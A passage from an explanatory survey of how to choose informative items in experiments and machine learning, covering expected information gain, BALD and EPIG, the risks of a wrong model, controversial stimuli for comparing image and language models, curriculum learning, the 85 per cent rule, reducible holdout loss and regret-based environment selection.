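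Uncertainty sampling would choose the 10-second delay, because its 50% prediction is less certain than the 25% prediction at 60 seconds. An error-seeking rule that estimated the loss from the averaged prediction would also choose the 10-second delay, since the expected squared error is 0.25 there and 0.19 at 60 seconds.

Psychologists call this method adaptive design optimization when they use it to choose each participant's next stimulus. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023) explain in *Knowing what to know* that the computer updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule after each response and uses the updated probabilities as the prior for the next trial. Every participant can therefore get a different sequence of stimuli. The hypotheses can be different values of a trait, such as a person's ability, or rival theories of how people think.

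Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, built software that chooses the most informative item quickly enough for online experiments, and tested it in simulations and on 200 people. Their adaptive ability test needed 30–40% fewer trials than a static one.

*Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (Tyagi, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2026) uses expected information gain to choose the strength of magnetic pulses to the brain. The aim is to map how strongly a muscle responds at each intensity, including the threshold at which it begins to respond. In a simulated study of a treatment that shifts this threshold, the adaptive design needed 11 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, compared with 16 for evenly spaced intensities and 15 for an existing method for finding thresholds. Choosing each pulse took less than 5 seconds, fast enough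 for a real session. However, the simulated participants came from the same kind of statistical model that the design uses, so the comparison doesn't test what happens if that model is wrong. Tyagi and colleagues also tried the design on eight real people, but didn't collect data by the other methods.

### Subtracting the noise

Calculating the gain from its definition takes a new set of probabilities over hypotheses for every candidate and every possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using an equivalent formula:

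EIG(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the expected noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the experimenter knew which hypothesis was true. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) because the score is high when individual hypotheses make confident predictions that conflict.

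In the forgetting example, the 10-second delay has 1 bit of total uncertainty and 1 bit of noise, which leaves 0 bits. The 60-second delay has 0.81 bits of uncertainty and 0.64 bits of noise, which leaves the same 0.17 bits as before. Any item with a 50% chance of either outcome under every hypothesis scores zero for the same reason, though uncertainty sampling would rank it first.

Counting a committee's votes can also overrate items on which every member is nearly undecided. If one member gives yes a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, they vote for different answers, and the item looks like a perfect split. BALD uses the probabilities instead of the votes, so it gives this item a score of about 0.0003 bits.

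Houlsby and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and plain uncertainty sampling and committee voting did poorly. Across all the classification datasets, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to get close to the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool. But uncertainty sampling did just as well on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those datasets had little noise.

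The comparison with error-seeking is easiest to see with squared error. Let m be the learner's average prediction and p_θ the prediction of hypothesis θ. If θ is true, the correctable error is (p_θ − m)². The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it can average over them:

expected squared error = average noise + average of (p_θ − m)².

At 60 seconds this is 0.1475 + 0.04 = 0.1875. Error-seeking selection ranks items by the whole sum, whereas an information rule ranks them by something like the second term alone. BALD is an information rule of this kind that uses entropies instead of squares. If the noise is the same on every item and the learner's probabilities are accurate, both rules choose the same item under squared error.

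Error-seeking and information gain choose differently in two situations. On noisy items, the first term is large, so error-seeking keeps selecting items whose answers teach the learner nothing, and information gain is clearly better. Error-seeking can do better on confident mistakes. If every hypothesis that the learner takes seriously gives the same wrong answer, the second term is zero, however large the real error is, because an information rule can only choose between possibilities that the learner has already considered. AutoRA's popper network might still find the mistake if the theory's past errors point to it.

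### Information that nobody needs

BALD favours items that give any information about the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue that much of this information may be irrelevant to the predictions people want. In their extreme example, the unknown is a curve, and measuring it at one point is informative only about points nearby. We want to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but we measure it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the total information about the curve goes to infinity, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

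This happens in practice with large pools, which contain more strange items. In one experiment with 100,000 unlabelled points, BALD did much worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extremes, and a bigger pool made its results worse.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the answer y* to a target item x*:

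EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of [H(y* | x*) − H(y* | x*, x, y)].

The target items come from the population on which the model will be used. Maximising EPIG amounts to minimising the expected future loss, which was Roy and McCallum's goal, but it doesn't require retraining the model for every candidate. EPIG can take more computation than BALD.

In one test, the pool contained handwritten digits from 0 to 9, but the task was only to tell 1s from 7s. EPIG had its clearest lead over BALD in this test, because BALD doesn't account for the fact that the other digits matter less. EPIG also did well when the researchers drew the target items from the pool itself, so it doesn't need a perfect description of the target population.

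This seems a good reply for machine learning, where people mostly care about predictions. But in psychology, the experimenter often wants information about the parameter itself, such as a patient's sensitivity to visual contrast. Focusing on predictions can also neglect something useful. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG doesn't account for learning the hyperparameters, the settings that control things like how smooth the model expects a curve to be.

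*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to tabular foundation models. These are pre-trained networks that read labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of new rows without further training, much as a chatbot picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The method adds a candidate row to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how the predictions for the target rows would change. If no label would change them, the score is zero. This avoids the retraining that was the main computational burden in Roy and McCallum's approach. In principle, the same calculation could choose examples for a language model's prompt, though running the model for every candidate and label could take a lot of computation.

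### When the prior or the model is wrong

Every information rule uses the learner's beliefs both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. If those beliefs are wrong, the learner may keep asking questions that seem informative only because of the mistake.

The harm from a wrong prior depends on what the experimenter is trying to learn. Sloman and colleagues simulated ability tests in which the prior was centred on the wrong level. After 31 questions, the adaptive design with the wrong prior still gave the true ability a higher probability than a fixed design with the right prior did. In simulations of memory, the adaptive design beat the fixed one whenever both had the same prior, but a fixed design with the right prior generally beat an adaptive design with a badly wrong prior.

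Choosing between theories is riskier. In the forgetting example, suppose that forgetting does level off, but at 15% recall instead of the 45% the experimenter assumed. The experimenter keeps testing the 60-second delay because the 10-second delay seems to offer no information. In 20 trials, a typical person recalls 3 words and forgets 17. Each recalled word multiplies the odds of the true theory by 0.45/0.05, or 9, and each forgotten word multiplies them by 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58. The odds are then about 15 to 1 against the true theory.

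A real adaptive experiment would update the 45% estimate as data came in, so it could recover. But Sloman and colleagues found the same kind of error in simulations that did update, using two standard theories of memory and priors that researchers might well consider neutral. Inference favoured the wrong theory, at least at first, and the error was worse with adaptive selection than with a fixed design.

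One remedy is to learn the parameters before comparing the theories. Sloman and colleagues describe a study of how people value delayed rewards that used three quarters of its trials for this. The approach works, but each participant had to complete 80 trials, which would be hard to justify if each trial were a medical procedure. They also tried choosing trials to give information about the theory and its parameters together, and found no consistent benefit. Their least demanding suggestion is to simulate the experiment beforehand with several different populations, to see whether it would find the right theory.

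The problem is more serious if none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, illustrate this with a true relationship of y = x² and a model that allows only straight lines through the origin, y = βx. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1. The most informative measurement is at x = 1, where a small change in slope has the largest effect on y. For a model like this, the results never change which measurement is most informative, so the experimenter measures only at x = 1 and settles on a slope of 1. The average squared error over the whole range is then 1/30. Measuring at random values of x would give a slope of 0.75 and an error of 1/80, so active learning ends up with more than twice the error, even with unlimited data.

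The line y = x is most wrong at x = 0.5, where it predicts 0.5 and the true value is 0.25. A measurement there would reveal the error, but error-seeking selection might also miss that point. An error predictor trained only on measurements at x = 1, where the line is correct, would have no errors to learn from.

In simulations, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues found that the bias was larger when the model was a worse match for the truth, and smaller when they assumed more noise in the observations. Weighting the observations to correct for how they were selected can also help.

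Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the error down to show what the choice of items can change. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best model of the allowed kind, and f̂ the model that the learner ends up with. Averaging over the items that matter,

error = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

The kind of model determines the first term, which is 1/80 in the straight-line example. The second term comes from limited or unrepresentative observations and is 1/48 in that example. The third is zero there, but with nonlinear models it can be negative when the data shift the fitted model in the opposite direction to its built-in error. Tang and colleagues therefore score items on information gain, how well they represent the target population, and whether they are likely to have this cancelling effect. In their experiments, this did better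 than rules that used information gain alone, representativeness alone, or only those two together.

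## Choosing items on which rival models disagree

Researchers often want to know which of several finished models best matches reality. They can look for items on which the models give incompatible answers, since at least one model must be wrong on each. An item that one model gets badly wrong may not help them, because the rivals may get it wrong too. Finding disagreements requires no answer key, and somebody has to find the right answers afterwards only for the few items chosen. Query by committee also looks for disagreement, but among variants of a single learner.

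A short inequality shows how much a disagreement guarantees. Suppose two models give yes the probabilities a and b, and the true probability is q, which nobody knows. Then

|a − b| ≤ |a − q| + |b − q|,

so at least one model is off by at least half the gap between them. On item C in the invented example, the models gave 0.2 and 0.85, so one of them had to be off by at least 0.325, whatever the truth was. The noise term q(1 − q) doesn't appear in the inequality. A gap of zero guarantees nothing, however. If both models give 0.9 when the truth is 0.1, the search passes over the item.

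### Maximum differentiation competition

In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) developed this approach for models of perception, such as those that predict how good a picture looks to people. A computer creates two stimuli that one model scores as equal and a rival model scores as differently as possible. It then creates another pair with the models' roles reversed. If people easily see a difference between two stimuli that a model scores as equal, that model is wrong.

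Wang and Simoncelli's simplest example is the contrast between a square and a darker background. One model says that perceived contrast is the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts from a square of 40 on a background of 20. The method then produces these stimuli:

| Stimulus | Background | Square | Difference model | Ratio model |
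|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| D | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

The difference model is wrong if B and C look clearly different in contrast, and the ratio model is wrong if D and E do. Both models could be wrong.

Wang and Simoncelli then compared two measures of how much a distorted photograph differs from the original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, while structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. They created 200 pairs of images from ten photographs with ten levels of added noise, each pair matched on one of the two measures. Five people then chose the better-looking image in each pair. At low noise levels, people were guessing. At medium and high levels, they could tell apart two images with equal mean squared error much more reliably than two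 with equal structural similarity, so structural similarity was the better model.

If people can't tell the two images apart, that means little, because the search can get stuck before it finds the most different pair. If they can, the result counts against the model however the search found the pair. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma and colleagues compared 16 models of image quality by selecting pairs of images from a database, rather than creating new images for each pair of models. The database held 94,880 distorted images that they had made from 4,744 originals.

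### Controversial images

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) extended the idea to neural networks that classify images. Networks that label nearly every test image correctly also agree with one another on nearly every image, even if they work in different ways. For example, an ordinary test set would not reveal that a network was telling pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners tend to photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

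A controversial stimulus is one to which two models give clearly different responses. For models A and B and categories ya and yb, the basic score of an image x is

min{pA(ya|x), pB(yb|x)},

where pA(ya|x) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains ya. If A is 90% sure of a 7 and B is 80% sure of a 3, the score is 0.8. Both models have to be confident for the score to be high.

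The networks in this study judged each category separately, so they could detect a 3 and a 7 in the same image. If both networks gave both digits 95%, the basic score would be 0.95 even though they agreed completely. Golan and colleagues therefore used a fuller score,

min{pA(ya|x), 1 − pA(yb|x), pB(yb|x), 1 − pB(ya|x)},

which would be 0.05 in that case. Ideally they would have used expected information gain, but it is hard to calculate for such complex networks without strong assumptions.

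Golan and colleagues created the images by gradient ascent. Starting from random noise, they calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, shifted the pixels in the direction that raised it, and repeated this until the score stopped rising. If the final score was below 0.85, they started again from new noise, up to five times, and they counted an image as controversial only if it reached 0.75. Because the search starts from noise, anything recognisable in the final image comes from the models.

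The first experiment used nine models that recognise handwritten digits, trained on the standard MNIST dataset. Ten digits make 90 ordered pairs, so Golan and colleagues tried to make 90 images for each of the 36 pairs of models. They chose 20 images per pair of models, favouring high scores and targeting every digit equally often. Thirty people saw these 720 images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image. The second experiment used seven models that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, with 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, with 30 new people and new images each time.

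The table gives the average correlation between the models' probabilities and people's ratings for some of the models.

| Task | Model | Controversial images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ABS, generative | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| Digits | Best adversarially trained network | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| Digits | Small VGG, a standard network | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |
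| Photographs | JEM-20, hybrid | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |
| Photographs | Best adversarially trained network | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Photographs | Fine-tuned VGG-16, a standard network | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Photographs | Wide-Resnet, a standard network | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |

A standard network learns only which label goes with which image. A generative model such as ABS learns what images of each digit look like, then classifies an image by picking the digit that best accounts for it. JEM-20 is a hybrid that learns to do both. An adversarially trained network learns from images altered to make it choose the wrong label.

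ABS and JEM-20 predicted people's judgments best overall. When the search targeted disagreement between two standard networks, it usually produced images that people couldn't recognize, which is evidence against both networks. When it targeted disagreement between a standard network and ABS, the image almost always looked like the digit that ABS detected.

The most useful comparison is between JEM-20 and Wide-Resnet, because they have the same architecture. JEM-20 does far better on controversial images and slightly better on ordinary ones, which supports the idea that learning what images look like makes a model more human-like. However, JEM-20 also adjusts its input before classifying it, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that learning.

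However, the overall ranking depends on the mix of images. ABS ranked first on a set of 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, but on the ordinary digits alone it did worse than every standard network. JEM-20's small lead over the adversarially trained networks on controversial photographs was not statistically significant. In both experiments, the average rating of the other participants predicted each person's responses better than any model did, so no model fully explained the responses.

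### Controversial sentences

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to nine language models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, a forerunner of today's chatbots. One hundred people saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter.

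On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models agreed on most pairs and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues then searched for pairs of real sentences on which two models disagreed. In one pair, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", with log probabilities of −32.26 and −50.72. ELECTRA ranked the two sentences the other way, as did all ten people who saw the pair. Vernon Roche is a video-game character, whom the participants may not have known. On pairs like these, all of the nine models except GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA predicted people's choices significantly worse than other people did.

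They also created new sentences by replacing words one at a time. Starting from a real sentence n, the search looks for a sentence s that solves

minimise log p(s | model A), subject to log p(s | model B) ≥ log p(n | model B).

For instance, to lower a sentence's probability under GPT-2 without lowering it under ELECTRA, the search changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Running the search again with the models' roles reversed gives a second sentence, and together they make a controversial pair. These pairs separated the models even more clearly, and only GPT-2's accuracy was not significantly below that of predictions from other people.

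But GPT-2, like every other model, scored below chance on another comparison. People chose between a real sentence and an altered one that the model being tested rated at least as likely, and they usually chose the real one.

### Scores that depend on the opponents

When two models disagree about which of two sentences a person will choose, each human answer matches exactly one of them, so their accuracies on such pairs add up to 100%. A model with 30% accuracy was wrong in most of its disagreements with these particular rivals, but it might still predict ordinary choices well. The two-word frequency table, for example, fell far below 50% on the synthetic pairs but did quite well on random ones.

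For this reason, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) treats accuracy on such items as a way to compare models rather than as an absolute benchmark. The study tested how well six networks predict how different two faces look to people. Random pairs of faces didn't identify a best network, and neither did pairs chosen to range from very similar to very different, although people judged those pairs consistently. Controversial pairs did identify one, a network trained to infer the underlying features of a face from its image.

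The same caution applies to newer work on language models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten reward models, which score chatbot responses and help to train chatbots. For responses a₁ and a₂ to the same prompt, they measured the disagreement between reward models A and B as

|[sA(a₁) − sA(a₂)] − [sB(a₁) − sB(a₂)]|,

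where s is a model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They took the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairs of models and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. The top reward model agreed with Claude in 91.6% of its cases and the bottom one in 24.9%. The average over all ten was 49.9%, close to the 50% that direct disputes would produce.

The lowest-ranked model had done much better on RewardBench 2, an existing benchmark. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks can overstate how well a reward model handles new cases. But the new ranking is based on a few extreme cases and a single AI judge's preferences, so it isn't clear which ranking better predicts performance in ordinary use.

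Extreme cases can also be nearly identical, as AutoRA's ten picks were. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) uses a similar method to choose instructions for comparing chatbots, but adds a constraint that favours varied instructions.

### Errors that all the models share

The most serious limitation is that the search can't find mistakes that all the candidate models make. This matters for neural networks because they often learn from the same data, and an image made to fool one network may also fool another. Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes.

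Comparing real sentences with altered ones partly solves this problem. When GPT-2 disagreed with another model, people usually agreed with GPT-2, but their preference for real sentences still exposed its errors, even when the search paired it with a much weaker model. The other model in the pair had to reject the altered sentence, though, so the search would have missed a mistake common to all nine models. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues leave the search for such mistakes to future work.

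### Images unlike anything in ordinary life

A second objection is that the synthetic images may be irrelevant. A digit classifier isn't designed to classify patterned noise, so its outputs for these images may be little evidence of how well it explains the way people read digits.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte reply that unusual images severely test a model's built-in assumptions. A large network can match people on familiar images by using clues that people ignore, but to predict people's responses to very unfamiliar images, it has to generalise as people do. ABS also kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

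This is a good reply if the aim is to explain human vision, since people respond to strange images and a complete theory should predict how. It matters less to someone who needs a classifier for ordinary digits, for whom ABS would be a poor choice. Some of the human ratings may also reflect the instructions more than what people saw. In pilot runs of the photograph experiment, a minority of people gave every category a zero on any unnatural image. Golan and colleagues then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25% to anything it reminded them of, and offered a $5 bonus for doing well.

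Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, addressed much of this objection by searching the inputs of an image generator trained on photographs instead of changing pixels directly. The resulting images still look odd, but they contain object-like forms. The study produced 1,008 images on which adversarially trained classifiers, drawn from a set of four, disagreed. Ten people sorted each image into one of the two disputed categories. They mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's own choice about 86% of the time.

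The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because every choice matched one of the two classifiers that disagreed, so the informative result is that none did much better than the others. When simulated choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

Each of the four classifiers did better on images that targeted the others, at 64.6% to 72.0%, so many of the failures were specific to the targeted classifier. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 similar classifiers that were not used to create the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That gap is better evidence of a general mismatch with human vision, although the images are still ones on which classifiers of this kind tend to disagree.

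### Comparison with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixels slightly until the model's label changes. To call the new label wrong, the attacker needs to know the true label of the altered photograph, and usually assumes that a small enough change leaves it the same.

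That assumption restricts the search to tiny changes. After a larger change, a picture of a 3 might look like a 7, and the model would be right to classify it as one. Text is even harder because readers can see every changed word. Attackers often swap in synonyms to preserve the meaning, but the swaps frequently change it.

Controversial stimuli avoid the problem because the search only has to make two models disagree. The search can change an image by any amount, and people need to judge only the final image. If two models disagree about an image, it is an adversarial example for at least one of them. But an adversarial example that fools both models in the same way causes no disagreement, so a search for disagreement would miss shared errors that an attack with a trusted label can find.

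Adversarial training also uses only small changes to training photographs. It teaches a classifier to keep its answer the same under those changes, but doesn't directly teach it how to classify images that differ more. Among the 17 additional classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between resistance to adversarial attacks and agreement with people.

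## Curricula and the choice of items of middling difficulty

Disagreement between trained models is a poor guide to what a model should be trained on. An old view in education is that learners gain most from tasks they can almost do. A child who has mastered addition gains little from more addition, and nothing yet from calculus. If the same is true of models, items of middling difficulty are the best training data. Machine learning researchers came to this view fairly late. Before that, they mostly followed one of two simpler, opposing policies, either starting with easy items or concentrating on items the model got wrong.

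### Easy first and hard first

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, named and defined the easy-first policy. Let P(z) be how often item z occurs in the full training data. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, a curriculum draws items in proportion to W(z)P(z), where the weight W(z) is between 0 and 1. Early on, the weights favour easy items. As λ rises, no weight falls and the mix of items becomes more varied. Every weight is 1 at the end, so the learner finishes on the full data.

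Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best when it spent half of the training time on these easy shapes. This network had seen more images in total than one trained without the easy shapes, so they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did worse. They compare a curriculum to an optimisation method that first solves a smoothed version of a problem and then starts the real problem from that solution.

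Easy items can also help by being less noisy. Bengio and colleagues generated two overlapping clusters of points and removed those that even the best possible classifier would get wrong. A classifier trained on the rest had an error rate of 16.3% on new data, compared with 17.1% for one trained on all the points. Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, uses the model's loss to decide which items are easy. It trains only on items with a loss below some threshold, then raises the threshold in stages. Mislabelled items tend to have a high loss, so they enter training late.

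The best-known hard-first method is boosting, which dates from the 1990s and combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Each new classifier trains on the same items, but with more weight on those the previous one got wrong. In AdaBoost, the standard version, the misclassified items receive half the total weight. If a classifier gets two of ten equally weighted items wrong, those two then weigh 0.25 each, and the other eight weigh 0.0625 each.

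Later methods applied the same policy to neural networks. Online hard example mining (2016) trains a network to find objects in photographs, updating it only on the image regions with the highest loss. Prioritized replay (2015) stores the past experiences of an agent that learns by trial and error, and replays most often the ones the agent predicted worst.

Hard-first methods work if a high loss is mostly error that training can correct. If one of the two misclassified items in the boosting example has the wrong label, good classifiers' predictions will keep differing from that label, and the item's weight will keep growing. Easy-first methods treat a high loss as a sign that the item is noisy or that the model can't learn it yet. They are safer with bad labels, but as Mindermann and colleagues point out, they have no way to skip items that the model has already learnt.

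### When the order matters

Animals seem to learn better when a task gets harder in stages. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the research to a 1927 experiment on dogs and notes that the results for artificial networks have been much less clear.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out why. They scored each image by how reliably networks that had not trained on it classified it. Each classifier started training on part of the data and received the rest on one of 180 schedules. The images were ordered from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or at random.

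With the usual amount of training, the order of the examples made no difference. Many schedules beat the average ordinary training run, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average by chance. The advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues compared the schedules with the best of a similar number of ordinary runs.

Order did matter when training was very short. With 1,760 or 352 steps instead of 17,600, putting easy images first improved accuracy, but putting hard images first did not. Easy-first training also won by a large margin at every level of label noise when Wu and colleagues shuffled between 20% and 80% of the labels. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% in effect left out the mislabelled images, so that benefit came from filtering the data rather than ordering it.

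Those results came from image classifiers of six years ago, but recent results for language models are mostly similar. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage for curricula over random order on synthetic reasoning tasks, whether the models learnt from worked answers or by reinforcement learning. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a model learning to write designs for neural networks usually reached the same peak performance with random order as with a curriculum, but its performance fluctuated more during training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) is a partial exception, because reversing one easy-to-hard order lowered a small model's accuracy through most of training.

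### The 85 per cent rule

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, worked out exactly how hard items should be for one simple kind of learner. The learner chooses between two answers, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. It perceives the true strength of the evidence, Δ, plus random noise, which learning reduces. If β is the learner's precision (1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise), the error rate is F(−βΔ), where F(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

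The best items are those on which a small gain in precision lowers the error rate most. With normally distributed noise, that effect is proportional to

Δ × exp(−(βΔ)²/2).

On easy items Δ is large and the exponential is almost zero, because the learner is already nearly always right. On very hard items Δ is almost zero, so extra precision barely helps. Learning is fastest at βΔ = 1, where the error rate is F(−1), or 15.87%, so the learner should be right about 84% of the time, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%. To keep accuracy at that level, the items have to get harder as the learner improves. In theory, precision then grows with the square root of training time, while on items of fixed difficulty it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of time.

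Simulations supported the rule, including one with a small network that classified handwritten digits. In another, the perceptron, an early neural network, also learnt fastest at an error rate of about 16%, even though it changes only when it makes a mistake and so might be expected to learn fastest from the items it gets wrong most often.

The figure depends on the assumptions, though. Other noise distributions give 82% or 75%, and for a Bayesian learner with a perfect memory, the order of a given set of items makes no difference. Wilson and colleagues tested only simulated learners, and only on two-way choices, where a guess is right half the time. The rule is therefore not a target for a language model that writes free answers, where a guess is nearly always wrong.

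### Learning progress and the noisy television

Trainers want improvement, and an item's difficulty is only a proxy for it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a curious machine should seek situations where its predictions are improving, rather than those where they are worst. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later tried a version of this on a robot dog. The robot grouped its possible actions, tracked how quickly its prediction errors fell in each group, and favoured the group where they fell fastest. It moved from simple activities to more complex ones without anyone setting the order.

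Seeking improvement avoids a problem that researchers call the noisy television. An agent that seeks large prediction errors will watch random static forever, because it can never predict the next picture. In 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel at random, and the agent took much longer to learn the maze. The coin flip in the invented example poses the same problem. An agent that seeks improvement would stop choosing either one, because its error never falls.

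However, measuring progress takes many attempts. Suppose a model's error rate on some type of item falls from 50% to 40%. If each rate is measured on 50 attempts, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, as large as the improvement. A model can also show no progress on a type of item just before it starts to succeed.

### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Mindermann and colleagues estimate what a model could learn from an item without waiting to see it improve. They score each item by its reducible holdout loss:

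loss of the model in training − loss of a reference model trained on separate, held-out data.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The trainer wants to know how much training on an item would improve predictions on the held-out data. By that rule, this equals how much training on the held-out data would improve the prediction of that item, which is much easier to estimate because a single reference model can be used for every item. Strictly, the reference model should also be trained on the main training data, but Mindermann and colleagues found that omitting that data did no harm in their tests.

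Suppose the model gives the recorded label of a mislabelled image a probability of 5%, and the reference model gives it 4%. Their losses (negative natural logarithms) are 3.00 and 3.22, so the score, which is the model's loss minus the reference model's, is −0.22. For a correctly labelled image, the model gives the label 20% and the reference model gives it 80%. The losses are 1.61 and 0.22, so the score is 1.39. Choosing the image with the highest loss under the model would pick the mislabelled one, while choosing the highest score picks the correctly labelled one.

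The table shows the final accuracy models reached with each way of choosing training images. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and Clothing-1M is a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled.

| Dataset | Highest loss | Random order | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 28% | 85% | 91% |
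| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |

Choosing the items with the highest loss beat random order on the ordinary version of CIFAR-10, so hard-first training can work when the labels are good. It did very badly when a tenth of the labels were randomised. Label noise doesn't fully explain the failures, since the method also did badly on the ordinary CIFAR-100. Items can also have high loss because they are unusual. When Mindermann and colleagues made most of the categories in CIFAR-100 rare, choosing by loss took more images from the rare categories than random selection did, although few test images came from those categories.

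On Clothing-1M, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random order, averaged over several kinds of network. It reduced total computation by a factor of only 2.7, because scoring the items also takes computation. The reference model was only 62% accurate, but that was evidently enough to identify unpredictable items.

Subtracting the reference model's loss gives a low score both to noisy items and to learnable items that the reference model hasn't learnt. This weakness matters little if the aim is good average accuracy, but it could matter a lot if the trainer wants the model to do something that no available model can do. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the same subtraction to prioritized replay.

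### Choosing environments by regret

Trainers of game-playing agents and robots can generate unlimited practice environments, such as mazes. But a generator designed only to make the agent fail will produce mazes with no exit. To avoid this, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020, a method that searches for environments with high regret, meaning the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Regret is zero for an impossible maze, because no agent can do better, and also for a maze the agent has mastered. If the agent solves a maze 20% of the time and the best possible agent always solves it, the regret is 0.8.

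Nobody knows the best achievable score in a new maze, so PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its score instead. The generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's, which is an estimate of the first agent's regret. If both agents fail in a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator gets no reward for that maze. Prioritized level replay, from Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, keeps a list of levels the agent has already played and returns it to those where its predictions of its own score were furthest off.

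True regret is highest on solvable levels where the agent always fails, so it doesn't favour middling difficulty. But in 2024 Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that the usual estimates of regret tracked the agent's success rate more closely than its regret. They got better results by choosing levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The same quantity is central to how language models are now trained to reason.

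### Tasks that a checker marks right or wrong

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a problem, an automatic checker gives the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared reward is also p, and the variance of the reward is

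p − p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at both p = 0 and p = 1.

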